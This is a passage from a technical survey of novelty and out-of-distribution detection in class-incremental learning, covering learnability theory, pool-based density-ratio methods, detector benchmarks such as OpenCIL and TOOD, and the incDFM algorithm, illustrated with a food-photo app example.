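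The theory doesn't separate old classes from new ones in a mixed pool. If a second dataset contains dogs, which the model already knows, along with computers and cars, Kim and colleagues treat the dogs as further training data for the earlier task. Someone has to recognise the dogs first, and in their experiments all training data is labelled.

### Testing the link between detection and accuracy

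Kim and colleagues applied ODIN to 13 trained continual learning methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. For 12 of them, accuracy moved in the same direction as the detectors' average AUROC. Some of these changes were tiny (one method's accuracy fell by 0.03 points), so the count somewhat overstates the evidence. The exception was LwF, whose AUROC fell by 1.2 points while its accuracy rose by 6.6. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards later tasks that ODIN happened to correct.

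Kim and colleagues got a much larger effect by changing how the model learns each task. They combined HAT, which protects the neurons important to earlier tasks, with CSI, a training method for detectors that uses rotated images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. AUROC rose from 77.7 to 84.5 and accuracy from 41.1% to 63.3%.

CSI also improved within-task accuracy, from 84.0% to 92.0%, so better detection explains only part of the gain in final accuracy. A correct final answer requires both the right task and the right class within it, so dividing final accuracy by within-task accuracy gives the share of images assigned to the right task, among those with the right within-task answer. That share rose from 49% to 69%. Most of the gain therefore came from better task prediction, as the theory would suggest.

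AUROC is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different methods. A-GEM and HAT both have an AUROC of about 78, but their accuracies are 9.3% and 41.1%. Differences in within-task accuracy may explain part of this gap. Another possible reason is that AUROC is computed separately for each task's detector, so it doesn't measure whether different detectors' outputs are on comparable scales.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the methods with a pre-trained backbone on detecting classes from future tasks. Averaged over five experiments, DER++ had higher accuracy than MUC (66.9% against 58.8%) but a lower AUROC for the future classes (78.1 against 81.0). This fits the distinction between closed-world detection and detecting classes that are actually new.

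### Learning to detect novelty from old classes alone

*Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is learnable, but one of its assumptions is that novelty detection is learnable. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this assumption holds in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Their learner trains on labelled samples of old classes and has no new-class samples, even unlabelled ones, before the test. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution under consideration.

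Fang and colleagues prove that telling new classes from old is impossible if the distributions under consideration include all those in which old and new classes overlap. To illustrate the difficulty (this is not their proof), suppose that 10% of photos of known dishes show flat bread with cheese, and half of the photos after deployment show a new dish.

- If every photo of the new dish also shows flat bread with cheese, accepting such photos as old causes errors on 50% of all photos. Flagging them causes errors on only 5%.
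- If the new dish looks like nothing in the training data, flagging flat bread with cheese still causes errors on 5% of photos, and accepting it causes none.

The training photos are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both, however many photos of known dishes it has.

Ruling out overlap between old and new classes doesn't always make detection learnable. For detectors built on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping distributions if and only if the space of possible inputs is finite. They also find more favourable conditions, such as a finite number of possible old-class distributions that meet a further compatibility condition. They conclude that detection is learnable for images when old and new ones differ clearly in both content and style, which would probably include house numbers among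 food photos but not khachapuri among pizzas. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) qualifies some of these results by distinguishing uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, but detection can remain unlearnable even when old and new classes don't overlap.

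### What an unlabelled pool adds

In the flat-bread example, a pool would show whether the new dish looks like flat bread with cheese. Such photos make up 55% of the pool if the dish always looks that way and 5% if it never does.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, worked out the general argument. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the densities of old and new samples, which describe how common each kind of sample is, and let π be the share of new samples in the pool. The pool's density is

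q = (1 − π) · p_old + π · p_new

and dividing by p_old gives

q / p_old = (1 − π) + π · p_new / p_old

As long as π is above zero, q/p_old rises whenever p_new/p_old does, so both ratios rank samples in the same order. Ranking by p_new/p_old is the best possible, since it misses the fewest new samples at any given false-alarm rate. The learner can't compute that ratio directly, because it has no samples that it knows to be new, but it can estimate q/p_old by training a classifier to tell pool samples from stored old ones. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's output is s = q/(q + p_old), and s/(1 − s) equals q/p_old. The classifier needs neither labels for the new classes nor the value of π. (The novelty score in incDFM is a rough counterpart of this density ratio.)

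In the food app's pool of 2,000 old and 1,000 new photos, π is 1/3. Suppose flat bread with cheese makes up 3% of old photos and 30% of new ones. It then makes up 12% of the pool, so q/p_old is 4, and 83% of the flat bread photos are new. If noodle soup makes up 30% of old photos and 3% of new ones, q/p_old is 0.7, and about 5% of the soup photos are new.

A detector that uses only p_old flags samples that are rare among the old classes. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if new samples are spread evenly over the region that old samples occupy. A learner with a pool can also find new classes where old samples are common, because the pool will contain more samples there than the old classes alone would account for.

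Detection gets harder as new samples become rarer. Suppose a classifier flags one percentage point less of the pool than the best classifier with the same false-alarm rate. The difference is all new samples, so if new samples make up a fraction π of the pool, the classifier misses an extra 1/π percentage points of them. That is 3 points with two old samples per new one, and 21 points with twenty. Blanchard and colleagues also derive an error bound with separate terms for the pool and the stored samples, each roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of samples. A small replay store can therefore limit detection however large the pool is.

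They tested the idea on 18 mostly small datasets, using simple density estimates and no neural networks. The table compares detectors with and without a pool and gives AUROC for two of the datasets.

| Share of new samples in the pool | Datasets where the pool helped | AUROC, splice | AUROC, banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 of 18 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| 20% | 8 of 18 | 70.2 | 91.5 |
| 10% | 7 of 18 | 63.0 | 89.1 |
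| No pool | – | 41.5 | 92.4 |

On splice, the detector without a pool was worse than chance, so even a pool with few new samples helped considerably. On banana, the detector already worked well without a pool, and adding one helped only when half of its samples were new. At the 10% setting, some pools had fewer than ten new samples, so those results partly reflect a shortage of data. Blanchard and colleagues also tried mixing artificial, evenly spread samples into the pool, which makes the detector fall back on p_old when there is little other evidence to use. Versions of this hybrid had the best average rank at new-sample shares of 10% and 20%.

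### Estimating how many samples are new

Without knowing π, a learner can rank samples and use held-out old samples to set a false-alarm rate. But it needs π to know how many of the flagged samples are new, and sometimes even unlimited data don't determine π.

Suppose every photo looks like either flat bread or soup. Photos of known dishes are split evenly between the two, while a pool that mixes known dishes with one new dish is 70% flat bread and 30% soup. If the new dish never looks like soup, all the soup photos show known dishes, so known dishes make up 60% of the pool and the new dish 40%. But if about 21% of the new dish's photos look like soup, the new dish makes up 70% of the same pool, and if 30% do, it could make up the whole pool. The data therefore only show that the new dish's share is at least 40%.

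Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share consistent with the pool, which is 1 minus the minimum of q/p_old. Here that is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 40%. This equals the true share only if some region contains old samples and no new ones, or comes arbitrarily close to that. Otherwise it is too low. They also prove that a learner with finite data can calculate a lower bound on π without assumptions about the distributions, but that no useful upper bound exists for continuous data under the same conditions, so the learner can become confident that a pool contains new classes but never that it contains none.

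The problem is harder with several old classes. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) lets the frequencies of the old classes change, but assumes that the appearance of each class stays the same and treats everything new as one class. The shares are identifiable only if there is a region without new samples in which no old class's profile is a combination of the others'. This condition isn't sufficient, because the learner doesn't know which region it is. In the paper's example, images come in five types, and the table gives the percentage of each type.

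| Image type | Old class 1 | Old class 2 | Pool | New class, if 40% of the pool is new | New class, if 31% is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 56 | 35.6 | 17.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20.7 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 30.5 | 76.3 | 98.4 |

If the two old classes make up 30% each, the new class makes up 40%. If they make up 19% and 50%, the new class makes up 31%. Both solutions produce exactly the same pool, but one has no new samples in types 3 and 4, and the other has none in types 1 and 2.

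Garg and colleagues prove that either of two stronger conditions removes the ambiguity. One is that each old class has a region where no other class, old or new, appears. The other is that the new class doesn't overlap any old class, and the old classes' profiles are distinct in the same sense as before.

Changes in the relative frequencies of the old classes also distort the ranking by q/p_old. If the replay store holds equal numbers of ramen and pizza photos, but users upload 90% ramen and 10% pizza, q/p_old is 1.8 for ramen and 0.2 for pizza. Ramen then looks novel even though the pool contains no new dishes. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, first estimates the relative frequencies of the old classes in the pool, resamples the stored data to match, and then trains a classifier to separate the resampled data from the pool.

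On CIFAR-100, PULSE reached 63.4% accuracy, and its estimate of the share of new samples was off by 7.8 percentage points. A classifier that separated stored samples from the pool without correcting for frequencies had a smaller error on the share, 4.6 points, but reached only 45.8% accuracy. PULSE was also the most accurate method on the other six datasets, which included newsgroup posts and cell data, so its advantage isn't confined to images. But these were one-time tests, with no sequence of tasks in which errors could compound.

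### When old classes drift or overlap with new ones

Overlap violates Kim and colleagues' assumption that each image belongs to only one task. If some photos of khachapuri and cheese pizza are indistinguishable, no detector's loss can reach zero. A pool still gives the best possible ranking, but in the example where 83% of flat-bread photos were new, flagging all of them would be wrong for 17%. More photos wouldn't fix this, although features that capture finer details might. With partial overlap, a learner can still estimate the share of new samples if suitable regions contain only old classes. If the new class appears everywhere the old classes do, the smallest share of new samples that fits the pool will usually be lower than the true share.

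Drift (a change in how the old classes look) causes a different problem. If the old samples in the pool have density p′_old, the ratio becomes

q / p_old = (1 − π) · p′_old / p_old + π · p_new / p_old

A high ratio may now mean that a sample is new or that an old class has changed. Suppose ramen in dim light makes up 1% of stored photos but 10% of the known-dish photos in the pool. If π is 1/3, dim ramen gets a ratio of at least 6.7, while flat bread with cheese still gets 4 if it hasn't drifted, so the detector would flag the ramen first.

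The lower bound on π doesn't help either. Blanchard and colleagues note that testing whether a pool contains new samples is equivalent to testing whether stored and pool samples come from different distributions. If old classes drift, the distributions can differ even when the pool contains no new classes. Garg and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each old class keeps its appearance, and leave gradual changes to future work.

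## Which standard novelty detectors still work under continual training?

Researchers designed softmax confidence, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance for networks that stop changing once training ends. A continual learner's features and outputs change with every task, so a score that separated old from new classes after one task may stop working after the next. When each task retrains the whole network, simple output scores usually work best, though none of them works well. Mahalanobis distance tends to do badly in that setting but can be useful when the backbone stays frozen.

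### Known, forgotten and unseen images

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic study of the problem, *Continual Novelty Detection*. After each task, they sorted the test images into three groups. Known images belong to learned classes, and the model still classifies them correctly. Forgotten images also belong to learned classes, but the model used to classify them correctly and no longer does. Unseen images belong to classes from later tasks. In the food app, a ramen photo that the model used to recognise but now labels as sushi is forgotten, while a khachapuri photo is unseen. Ideally the app would tell these two apart, because it should relearn ramen under its existing name and add khachapuri as a new dish.

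Aljundi and colleagues used two sequences of tasks. One splits TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos in 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20 classes each. The other consists of eight datasets, from flowers and birds to letters and house numbers. They tested softmax, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a separate network that models what the training data look like.

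Detection got worse as the tasks went on. By the last test on TinyImageNet, softmax's AUROC for classes from earlier tasks was 64% without protection against forgetting, 77% with LwF, and 75% with MAS, which penalises changes to important parameters. Protecting old classes made the most recent ones somewhat harder to tell from unseen ones, with AUROC falling from 80% without protection to 77% with LwF and 74% with MAS.

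To see what happens to forgotten images, they measured the detection error, the average of the two error rates at the best possible threshold. Chance is 50%. The table gives the errors for LwF just before the last task.

| Detector | Eight datasets, forgotten vs unseen | Eight datasets, forgotten vs known | TinyImageNet, forgotten vs unseen | TinyImageNet, forgotten vs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
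| Softmax | 16.2 | 20.0 | 48.3 | 18.5 |
| ODIN | 1.3 | 33.1 | 46.1 | 26.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.9 | 48.8 | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| VAE | 50.0 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 47.2 |

On TinyImageNet, no detector could reliably tell forgotten images from unseen ones, and most errors with the other learners were above 40%. The AUROC for softmax with LwF was 38%, so forgotten images tended to score as slightly more novel than unseen ones. In a mixed pool, a detector like this would flag the forgotten ramen along with the khachapuri, and the model might then learn ramen a second time. The eight datasets are easier, probably because their images differ in style as well as content.

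The LwF and MAS results also depend on a task-identity oracle to select the output head, which especially helps softmax and ODIN. Plain replay with a single shared head needs no oracle. With replay and 25 stored images per class on TinyImageNet, softmax had an error of 30.6% when separating forgotten images from known ones, and 46.5% when separating forgotten images from unseen ones, the latter about as bad as with LwF.

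### Does a better learner also detect better?

Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCIL*, tested a wider range of methods, combining four class-incremental learners with 15 detectors. Nine of the detectors use the trained network as it is. The other six train an extra classifier on its features, only for detection, which leaves the learner's own accuracy unchanged. The old classes came from CIFAR-100 or from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and the unfamiliar images came from other datasets, such as handwritten digits and textures. All test images of old classes counted, including those the model misclassified. (Aljundi and colleagues' main AUROC figures leave out the misclassified ones, which makes detection look easier than it would be in an unlabelled pool.)

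With ten CIFAR-100 classes per task, AUROC averaged over the 15 detectors ranged from 69.2 for the learner BiC to 74.7 for FOSTER. On CIFAR-100, the most accurate learners were also the best at detecting new classes. This did not hold on ImageNet-1K, where WA was more accurate than BiC (52.2% against 49.6%) but had a lower AUROC (67.0 against 69.4).

The ranking of detectors also changed with the learner. Relation, which compares an image's features with those of other images, was the best of the 15 detectors with WA on CIFAR-100 (AUROC 76.1) but the worst with iCaRL, a replay method (64.4).

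Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, paired each of 15 learners with each of 14 detectors. They also trained six of the learners in three modified ways, for a total of 462 combinations. Their unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100 classes that later tasks will introduce, so the test is closer to the food app than one with digits or textures. The table gives softmax results for learners with unmodified training, with accuracy averaged over all steps.

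| Learner | Accuracy, 10 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on all past data | 76.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| BiC | 62.0 | 68.0 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| DynamicER | 59.6 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| iCaRL | 57.7 | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| ER-ACE | 57.2 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Plain replay | 54.4 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| LwF | 45.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

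The model that keeps all past data has nearly the same AUROC no matter how many tasks the classes are split into. All the continual learners in the table get worse with more tasks, and with 20 tasks they trail that model by 10 to 20 points. Since the classes are the same in each case, this suggests that continual training itself causes much of the loss.

BiC is the most accurate of the continual learners, but ER-ACE has a higher AUROC in all three settings. DynamicER, which adds a new part to the network for each task, is second in accuracy and has the lowest AUROC. LwF has a higher AUROC than DynamicER, although its accuracy is 14 points lower.

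Across learners, the most dependable detectors were softmax confidence, the largest logit, energy and the entropy of the probabilities. Mahalanobis distance was among the weakest, but its AUROC was 12 points higher with iCaRL than with the model retrained on all data. iCaRL assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that such learners may suit detectors based on distance. Choosing the best learner and the best detector separately therefore doesn't guarantee the best pair.

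Changes to training can improve detection but may lower accuracy. Outlier Exposure trains the model to have low confidence on unrelated images, here 300,000 of them. With ten tasks, it raised BiC's AUROC by 7.4 points but lowered its accuracy by 6.2. For iCaRL it lowered both, AUROC by 7.6 points and accuracy by 32.8. PixMix, which blends training images with fractal patterns, had milder effects. It raised AUROC for all six learners, by 0.3 to 3.3 points, and lowered accuracy only for ER-ACE.

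### Repairing the output scores

In the OpenCIL experiments, learners became less confident about old classes than about many unfamiliar images, and they often assigned unfamiliar images to the latest classes with high confidence. Miao and colleagues designed bi-directional energy regularization (BER) to counter both problems. It trains an extra classifier for detection and adds two penalties to the usual loss.

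One penalty concerns the latest classes. BER blends pairs of images from different classes,

x̄ = β·x_i + (1 − β)·x_j

and uses the blends as stand-ins for unfamiliar images. It penalises the classifier if the energy of a blend is too low or that of a real image is too high. (As printed, the formula has both comparisons the wrong way round for the stated definition of energy, but the explanation in the text requires this version.) The other penalty concerns the old classes. BER mixes stored old-class images with images from the latest task, treats the results as additional old-class images, and penalises high energy on them.

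BER had the best AUROC for all four learners on both datasets, but its lead over the next best detector was only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Its lead over plain energy was larger, with AUROC rising from 70.4 to 74.2 for iCaRL on CIFAR-100. The gain depended on the type of unfamiliar image. AUROC rose from 86.6 to 91.6 on handwritten digits, but only from 70.7 to 71.6 on CIFAR-10 photos, which look much more like the old classes. A new dish among known dishes is probably closer to the CIFAR-10 case.

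Miao and colleagues also conclude that detectors with an extra classifier often beat those without one, but the average behind this conclusion includes BER. Without BER, the difference between the two groups ranges from −1.3 to +2.3 points, depending on the learner and dataset, so training an extra classifier doesn't reliably help by itself.

ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, got mixed results when they ran BER themselves. With iCaRL, BER raised the energy detector's AUROC from 65.9 to 73.5 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 58.1 to 57.7 on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from a single run, so the small drop may be due to chance.

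ElAraby and colleagues also show how energy scores can fail while a model still classifies old images well. They reverse the sign of the energy so that a high score means an image is familiar. With iCaRL on CIFAR-10, images from the first task scored about 18 on average right after that task, but only about 6 four tasks later. Unfamiliar images scored between 6 and 8. Replay had kept the correct class ranked first, which is enough for accuracy, but nothing had kept the scores high. They call this the confidence gap.

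Their method, TOOD, computes a separate score for the classes of each task t:

E_t(x) = log Σ_{c in task t} exp(f_c(x))

It then uses stored images to find the average score μ_t for each task and shifts all tasks to the level of the latest one, μ_latest. The basic version of the final score is

S(x) = max_t [E_t(x) + μ_latest − μ_t]

Suppose the food app learned ramen long ago and sushi recently. Stored ramen photos now score 6 on average in the ramen task, and stored sushi photos score 18 in the sushi task. A khachapuri photo scores 2 in the ramen task and 7 in the sushi task. Its overall energy score is about 7, so it looks more familiar than a typical ramen photo. TOOD adds 12, the difference between the two averages, to every score in the ramen task. A typical ramen photo then scores 18, and the khachapuri photo scores 14, the larger of 2 + 12 and 7. At test time, TOOD doesn't need to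 know which task a photo belongs to. It only needs a record of which classes arrived together. On CIFAR-10, its results were stable with 50 to 100 stored images in total.

The table compares the detectors' AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the whole sequence. TOOD's scores include a small bonus for images that clearly match one task better than the others. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how poorly an image's features fit the training data.

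| Detector | iCaRL | BiC | DER | WA | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.0 | 68.3 | 69.0 | 74.2 | 66.3 |
| Energy | 65.9 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 78.1 | 72.2 |
| TOOD | 66.5 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 73.2 |
| ViM | 63.9 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.4 | 61.1 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 53.7 |

TOOD improved energy by 8.1 points with DER, a replay method that also stores the model's earlier outputs, but plain softmax was already almost as good as TOOD there. TOOD added very little with WA, which already rebalances the output layer. Even the best combination, TOOD with WA, had an FPR95 of 59%.

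### Do stored class statistics go stale?

Mahalanobis distance relies on stored class averages, which can go out of date. For example, with a single feature, ramen photos might have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 when the app learns them. Later training moves ramen photos to around 3, while photos of khachapuri, a new class, land at 0.5. If the app still uses the stored average of 0, the squared distance is 9 for ramen and 0.25 for khachapuri, so the detector wrongly flags the ramen as new. With an updated average of 3, the squared distances would be 0 and 6.25, and the detector would get both right. A classifier is less affected if replay keeps adjusting its output weights as the features move.

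Aljundi and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues did not update the old classes' averages when later tasks changed the network, and both name outdated statistics as a likely reason for the poor results. In the sequence of eight datasets, Mahalanobis distance worked well on the most recent task for most of the sequence, but its results on earlier tasks fluctuated. Outdated statistics would produce this pattern, because only the most recent task's statistics are up to date.

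At the end of that sequence, after the model had learned letters but not house numbers, the AUROC for forgotten against unseen images was 0.9%. The detector scored almost every forgotten image as more novel than almost every house number, which is the wrong order. The detection error of 49.9% doesn't reveal this reversal. Stale averages could explain why the forgotten images seemed so far away. But house numbers also look like letters, which would make them seem familiar even with up-to-date statistics.

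Other results suggest that staleness isn't the whole explanation. ElAraby and colleagues describe manifold crowding, in which each new task fills some of the feature space between the known classes and unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the median distance from an unfamiliar image to its nearest known neighbour fell by about 28% over five tasks, although the features of old classes had moved little. Updating the averages wouldn't restore that distance. Shifting and rescaling the distances for each task, much as TOOD does with energy, lowered AUROC by 0.8 points.

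They also found no significant correlation between how far a learner's features drifted and how much its detection performance fell (r = 0.37, p = 0.27), though drift did predict the loss of accuracy (r = 0.88). The p-value implies that there were only about 11 learners, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

Detectors that use features can still work after the network is retrained. NNGuide, for example, adjusts the energy score by an image's similarity to training images. In OpenCIL, it was the best of the nine detectors without an extra classifier for iCaRL on CIFAR-100, scoring 72.1 against 70.4 for energy. This may be because the benchmark applies each detector afresh after every task, so NNGuide could compare images using current features. But NNGuide doesn't work well in every setup. ElAraby and colleagues got AUROCs of only 43 to 58 for it on CIFAR-10.

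### What changes with a frozen backbone

If the feature extractor never changes, an old class's average stays valid as long as the class itself doesn't drift. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) come close to meeting this condition in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, BUILD, freezes a pre-trained image model and learns each task through small added modules, using masks to protect the parts that earlier tasks need. Each task has its own output head, and BUILD stores no old images. The researchers tested softmax and energy with and without a factor based on Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC for classes the model had not yet learned.

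| Dataset | Softmax | Softmax with Mahalanobis | Energy | Energy with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 92.1 | 84.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 78.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 5 tasks | 77.5 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 76.6 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 85.8 |

Combining Mahalanobis distance with the energy score improves results in every row, by 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the preserved features contain useful information that the energy score misses. Combining it with softmax helps on TinyImageNet but lowers the result by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, where plain softmax is the best of the four. These tests never use Mahalanobis distance alone, so they don't show that it beats output scores on preserved features.

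In the incDFM experiments, which also used a frozen backbone, Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on the eight datasets without task identities. But on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance fell behind softmax when both learned from the true new samples, and incDFM's feature-based score beat both. Stable features therefore help only if the detector also models the classes well.

Freezing the backbone doesn't protect the output scores, because the output layer keeps learning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) studied a model with a frozen backbone that learns each task through prompts, small sets of trainable vectors added to the model's input features. Its classifier replaces a single linear layer with many localised response curves, which is supposed to limit forgetting. The detector still made many more errors separating unseen classes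 from old classes than from recently learned ones. The researchers therefore narrowed the response curves for older tasks, so that images merely similar to an old class activate that class less.

Whether the backbone changes explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two groups of results. Retraining the whole network can make stored statistics out of date, whereas output scores at least come from the current network. With a frozen backbone the statistics stay valid, but later tasks can still disturb the output layer. The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the studies also differ in other ways. BUILD and Udayangani and colleagues used networks with extensive pre-training. ElAraby and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR images, as did Gupta and colleagues in their larger benchmark. Pre-trained features may simply separate unfamiliar classes better from the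 start.

Researchers could test this directly by computing Mahalanobis distance twice on one retrained network, once with the statistics saved when it learned each class and once with statistics recomputed from all the old training images. If stale statistics are the main cause, recomputing them should recover most of the lost AUROC, especially for the classes whose averages have moved furthest. If detection with recomputed statistics still declines as classes accumulate, crowding or poor features would be a better explanation. Running the same comparison on a pre-trained network, once frozen and once retrained, would separate the effect of pre-training from that of freezing. Both tests could use existing benchmarks, since researchers still have the old images even if the learner may not keep them.

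### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these studies train their models on labelled tasks that contain only new classes. The detector's output doesn't affect training, so if it flags a photo of ramen, a class the model has forgotten, as new, that counts as one error and the photo never enters training under a new label. The results therefore don't show how errors propagate, which was a problem for softmax in the incDFM experiments.

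The standard detectors also score each image separately, so they don't use the similarity among a thousand khachapuri photos in the same pool.

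## How can one new class be separated from old ones step by step?

The thousand khachapuri photos in the food app's pool resemble one another, and incDFM (incremental deep feature modeling) uses this to find them in rounds. It first picks the few photos that look least like any known dish. Then it fits a description to those photos, uses it to find more like them, and repeats. Rios and colleagues designed incDFM for pools that contain exactly one new class.

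### How far is a photo from a class?

A frozen backbone first turns each image into a feature vector u. The experiments used a ResNet50 network pre-trained on ImageNet photos without their labels. For each class, incDFM then runs principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the class's feature vectors vary most. These directions span the class's subspace.

Suppose there are only three features, and ramen photos differ a lot in the first two but hardly at all in the third. The ramen subspace is then the plane of the first two features. A ramen photo at (3, 4, 0.5) has its nearest point in the plane at (3, 4, 0), which leaves an error of 0.5. A khachapuri photo at (1, 2, 5) leaves an error of 5. This leftover distance is the feature reconstruction error:

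FRE(u, T) = ‖u − (T† ∘ T)u‖₂

T maps the vector to its coordinates in the subspace, and T† maps those coordinates back to the full feature space. The score comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), which applied it to models that learn only once. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the square of this score and describes it as the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace.

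FRE doesn't measure where a photo lies within the subspace. A photo at (300, 400, 0) would have an error of zero, although it is far from every ramen photo. FRE also depends on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that familiar images tend to have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, which makes their errors harder to tell apart. Suppose a ramen photo taken in dim light has a vector of length 10 and an FRE of 60% of that length, while a khachapuri photo has a vector of length 6.25 and an FRE of 80% of its length. The errors are 6 and 5, so the ramen looks more novel.

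### The loop

When a pool arrives, incDFM has one stored subspace T_k for each old class. It computes each photo's distance from the nearest one:

S_old(u) = min_k FRE(u, T_k)

The minimum is needed because a normal ramen photo is far from the pizza and sushi subspaces too. It only has to be close to one known dish to count as familiar. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Select the few percent of the pool with the highest S_old.
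2. Fit a new subspace to the selected samples.
3. Measure the FRE of every sample from this new subspace, S_new.
4. Give each remaining sample the score S = S_old / (λ · S_new).
5. Add the highest-scoring few percent to the selection and return to step 2.

A high score means that a sample is far from all old classes and close to the suspected new one, so the score roughly corresponds to the density ratio between new and old samples. The constant λ scales all scores in a round equally. It changes neither the ranking nor the stopping rule described below, so it can be set to 1.

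In the example, the dim ramen photo has an S_old of 6 and the khachapuri photo has 5, so the ramen ranks first. Suppose the first round selects many other khachapuri photos but neither of these two. The S_new values are then 8 for the ramen and 2 for the khachapuri. Their scores become 6/8 = 0.75 and 5/2 = 2.5, so the khachapuri now correctly ranks first.

The division also reduces the effect of vector length. The ramen photo's errors are 60% and 80% of its length, and 0.6/0.8 is 0.75 whatever the length is. The length cancels exactly if all subspaces share the same centre, and otherwise only roughly. This may be part of why the ratio works better than S_old alone, though Rios and colleagues don't give it as a reason for the ratio.

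The correction doesn't affect samples that incDFM has already selected, because the published algorithm never removes a sample from the selection. If the first round had picked the dim ramen photo, it would have stayed selected. Rios and colleagues therefore keep the percentage selected per round low.

### When to stop and what to store

The loop ends after a fixed maximum number of rounds, or earlier if no new samples seem to be left. To estimate how many are left, incDFM keeps a small validation set of old-class samples, which it sets aside from the samples it flagged at earlier tasks. Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials*, for the incDFM paper, give the rule as a count:

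N_left = number of pool samples with S > the P-th percentile of S in the validation set

P is a high percentile such as the 95th. The loop stops when N_left reaches zero, and no round may select more than N_left samples.

If the old samples in the pool resemble the validation samples, about 5% of them will score above the 95th percentile even when no new samples remain. In a pool with 2,000 photos of known dishes, that is about 100 photos. The loop would start selecting these once no khachapuri photos were left, unless it reached the maximum number of rounds first.

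After the last round, incDFM stores the final subspace as its description of khachapuri, which then counts as an old class. Later tasks add their own subspaces without changing this one, so the detector can't forget khachapuri the way a retrained network can. A subspace usually takes much less memory than stored images, but the detector also needs its validation samples. The classifier that learns from the flagged photos needs a replay store, which in the experiments held the features of 5 to 10% of the dataset.

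### What if the first picks are wrong?

Suppose most of the first picks are dim ramen photos. The new subspace then describes dim ramen. In the example, the ramen photo might now have an S_new of 1.5 and the khachapuri photo an S_new of 8, which makes their scores 4 and 0.63. The next round therefore selects more dim ramen photos, and the subspace fits them better still. The app may learn dim ramen as a new dish and leave the khachapuri in the pool.

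Mistakes scattered across different classes should do less harm, because ten unusual photos of ten different dishes have little in common. The main directions of variation would probably still come from the khachapuri photos around them. A group of old samples is dangerous when they resemble one another and lie far from their own class's subspace.

A high mixing ratio makes bad first picks more likely, because even a low false-alarm rate then lets in many old photos.

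The stopping rule limits how many old photos the loop can absorb, since only about 5% of them should score above the 95th percentile. But it can't recover the khachapuri photos, which now have low scores. Rios and colleagues don't report what share of the first picks were new, so we can't tell how close their experiments came to this kind of failure.

### What the rounds add

The main experiments used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, handwritten letters (EMNIST), and photos of living things grouped into nine phyla (iNaturalist). Each sequence started with two classes and added one per task, with balanced pools. DFM, the one-shot version, stores subspaces in the same way but selects all new samples at once, by applying a single threshold to S_old. Rios (2022), in *Neuroscience inspired algorithms for lifelong learning and machine vision*, a doctoral dissertation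 that includes the same study, reports these average AUROC values:

| Dataset | incDFM | DFM | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 81.6 (ODIN variant) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 95.4 | 63.8 | 58.7 (Mahalanobis) |
| EMNIST | 98.7 | 75.4 | 67.7 (Mahalanobis) |
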